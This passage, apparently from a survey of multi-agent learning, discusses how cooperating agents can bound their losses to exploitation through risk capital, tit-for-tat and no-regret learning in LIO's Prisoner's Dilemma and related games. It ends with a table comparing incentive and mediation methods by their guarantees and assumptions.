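Without a contract or a mediator, an agent that cooperates takes a risk. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the agent can't avoid this risk altogether, because complete safety in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires constant defection. But the risk can be very small. A strategy is ε-safe if its expected return is never more than ε below the agent's security level, whatever its opponent does. This ε is the agent's risk capital. If the agent gains from cooperating, it adds the gain to its capital and can risk more later.

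LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma, played without payments, shows how quickly this can work. The security level is −2 per round, and cooperating with a defector brings 1 less than that. An agent with capital K can therefore cooperate with probability K, up to a maximum of 1, and risk no more than K in expectation. Suppose that two agents start with the same capital and can see each other's probabilities. If both cooperate with probability p, each one's average gain over mutual defection is

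p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

The first term covers mutual cooperation, the next covers rounds in which only this agent cooperates, and the last covers rounds in which only its partner does. Since p equals K, the capital doubles every round. Two agents that start with 0.01 cooperate fully by the eighth round. If one of them then defects forever, the other can lose at most its accumulated gains plus 0.01. If the agents see only each other's actions, progress is less smooth. Almost every early round includes a defection, so an agent must limit its risk to part of its capital at a time.

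This rule limits the total loss rather than the loss in any one episode. A lever-puller that has gained 1 in each of 600 rewarded episodes could continue through 600 unrewarded ones before it stopped, and by Chelărescu's per-episode measure its partner would have exploited it 600 times. A stricter agent could reset its capital from time to time so that old gains don't offset new losses.

Tit-for-tat limits losses more simply. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. When its partner first defects, tit-for-tat gets −3, 1 less than under mutual defection. It then defects until the partner cooperates again, and in that round it gets 0, a gain of 2. These losses and gains alternate, starting with a loss, so its running total never falls more than 1 below what constant mutual defection would give. This limit applies within one continuous game, so if each of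 LIO's five-round episodes starts a new game, tit-for-tat can lose 1 in every episode.

Tit-for-tat also resists an unequal division. Over a long game, the rounds in which only one player cooperates balance out, so both players earn nearly the same average. The extortioner described by Press and Dyson insists on three times its partner's gain. The gains can be both equal and in that ratio only if they are zero, which leaves the players with no surplus. Mistakes also lower both players' payoffs. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average −1.5 instead of −1 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

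Agents can learn similar strategies. Ivanov and colleagues note that LOLA can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only with two players and by making assumptions about how the opponent learns. A learned strategy may also be less safe than the fixed rule, since LOLA earned less against one version of M-FOS than it would have from mutual defection.

The equivalent rule for paid work would be to pull the lever only if the last pull earned at least 1. An agent using this rule would lose at most 1 when payments stopped. It would need to remember the last pull from one episode to the next, because a successful episode of Escape Room can end in one step. The two agents would also need a way to resume cooperating. Once the lever-puller quits, there are no pulls to pay for, so either its partner would have to pay in advance or the lever-puller would have to risk another unpaid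 pull.

### What low regret guarantees

Some learning rules limit an agent's losses even if nobody else is trustworthy. Suppose standing still always pays 0, and let G₁ to G_T be the agent's returns over T episodes, counting payments. Its regret against standing still is what it would have earned that way minus what it actually earned:

0 − (G₁ + … + G_T)

If acting alone returns zero, an agent's regret for not always acting alone equals its total loss. A no-regret learner's average regret can't stay above zero in the long run, so its average return can't stay below zero, however its partner changes the payments.

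Other agents' reactions can't change the reward for standing still, so the usual objection to regret as a baseline, that it ignores those reactions, doesn't apply here. The same argument works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Constant defection yields at least −2 per round against any opponent, so a no-regret learner's long-run average reward can't be lower than −2.

The guarantee takes time to become useful. Suppose an agent uses Hedge to choose between standing still and pulling the lever, and payments range from 0 to 2. A pull then returns between −1 and 1. With a suitable learning rate, the standard limit on Hedge's expected regret is

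2 × √(T × ln 2 / 2)

| Episodes | Largest expected total loss | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,177 | 0.0012 |

The average loss shrinks, though the possible total loss still grows. The figures are for an agent that finds out after every episode what a pull would have earned. An agent that sees a payment only when it pulls needs longer to reach the same average.

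Unlike the refusal action, low regret doesn't prevent cooperation. The learner also has low regret against always pulling the lever, so if its partner reliably pays 1.5, it learns to pull and its average return approaches 0.5. But single episodes can be bad, and the payer may keep the surplus, as the principal did in the contract example by Guruganesh and colleagues. The guarantee also stops holding if a designer freezes the policy.

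Givers can have the same protection if they choose their incentives by such a rule and count the full cost, which the LIO harvester in Cleanup did not. A designer could keep LIO and add a simple no-regret learner that decides before each episode whether to follow LIO's policy or do nothing. If doing nothing always earns a reward of 0, this would limit the long-run losses of both givers and recipients. It would offer little protection in the Coin Game, where an agent that does nothing still loses 2 whenever its rival takes a coin of the agent's colour.

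### How the methods compare

The guarantees in this table hold only under the assumptions beside them:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal action | None; exploitation fell in one small game | Agents learn which payments to refuse | Cooperation fails, or givers overpay |
| Look-ahead refusal | None; untested | Recipients can predict their own learning | Payments stop later than the agent can foresee |
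| Binding contracts | In equilibrium, each agent gets at least what it would get without the contract | One proposer, full information, automatic transfers | Proposer keeps the surplus; agents misjudge terms |
| Pareto Mediator | Delegating agents get at least what their submitted actions would give them | Mediator knows the agents' rewards | Submitted actions are already bad; unequal roles need payments |
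| Trained mediator | On average, committing pays at least as much as staying out, if training succeeds | Trusted mediator with accurate estimates | One agent gets most of the surplus; staying out becomes worse |
| DRIVE | Cooperation is the better choice in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma | Honest reports and comparable rewards | False reports; losses shift to the other agent in unequal roles |
| D3C | Sharing leaves the total reward unchanged | Agents report their rewards to one another | An individual may still lose |
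| Risk capital | Expected total is at most ε below the security level | Agent knows its security level | A partner can take back all past gains |
| Tit-for-tat | Total is at most 1 below mutual defection in LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma | One continuous game with visible actions | Mistakes set off retaliation |
| No-regret learning | Long-run average is no worse than standing still | Standing still always pays 0; learning continues | Bad episodes; payer keeps the surplus |
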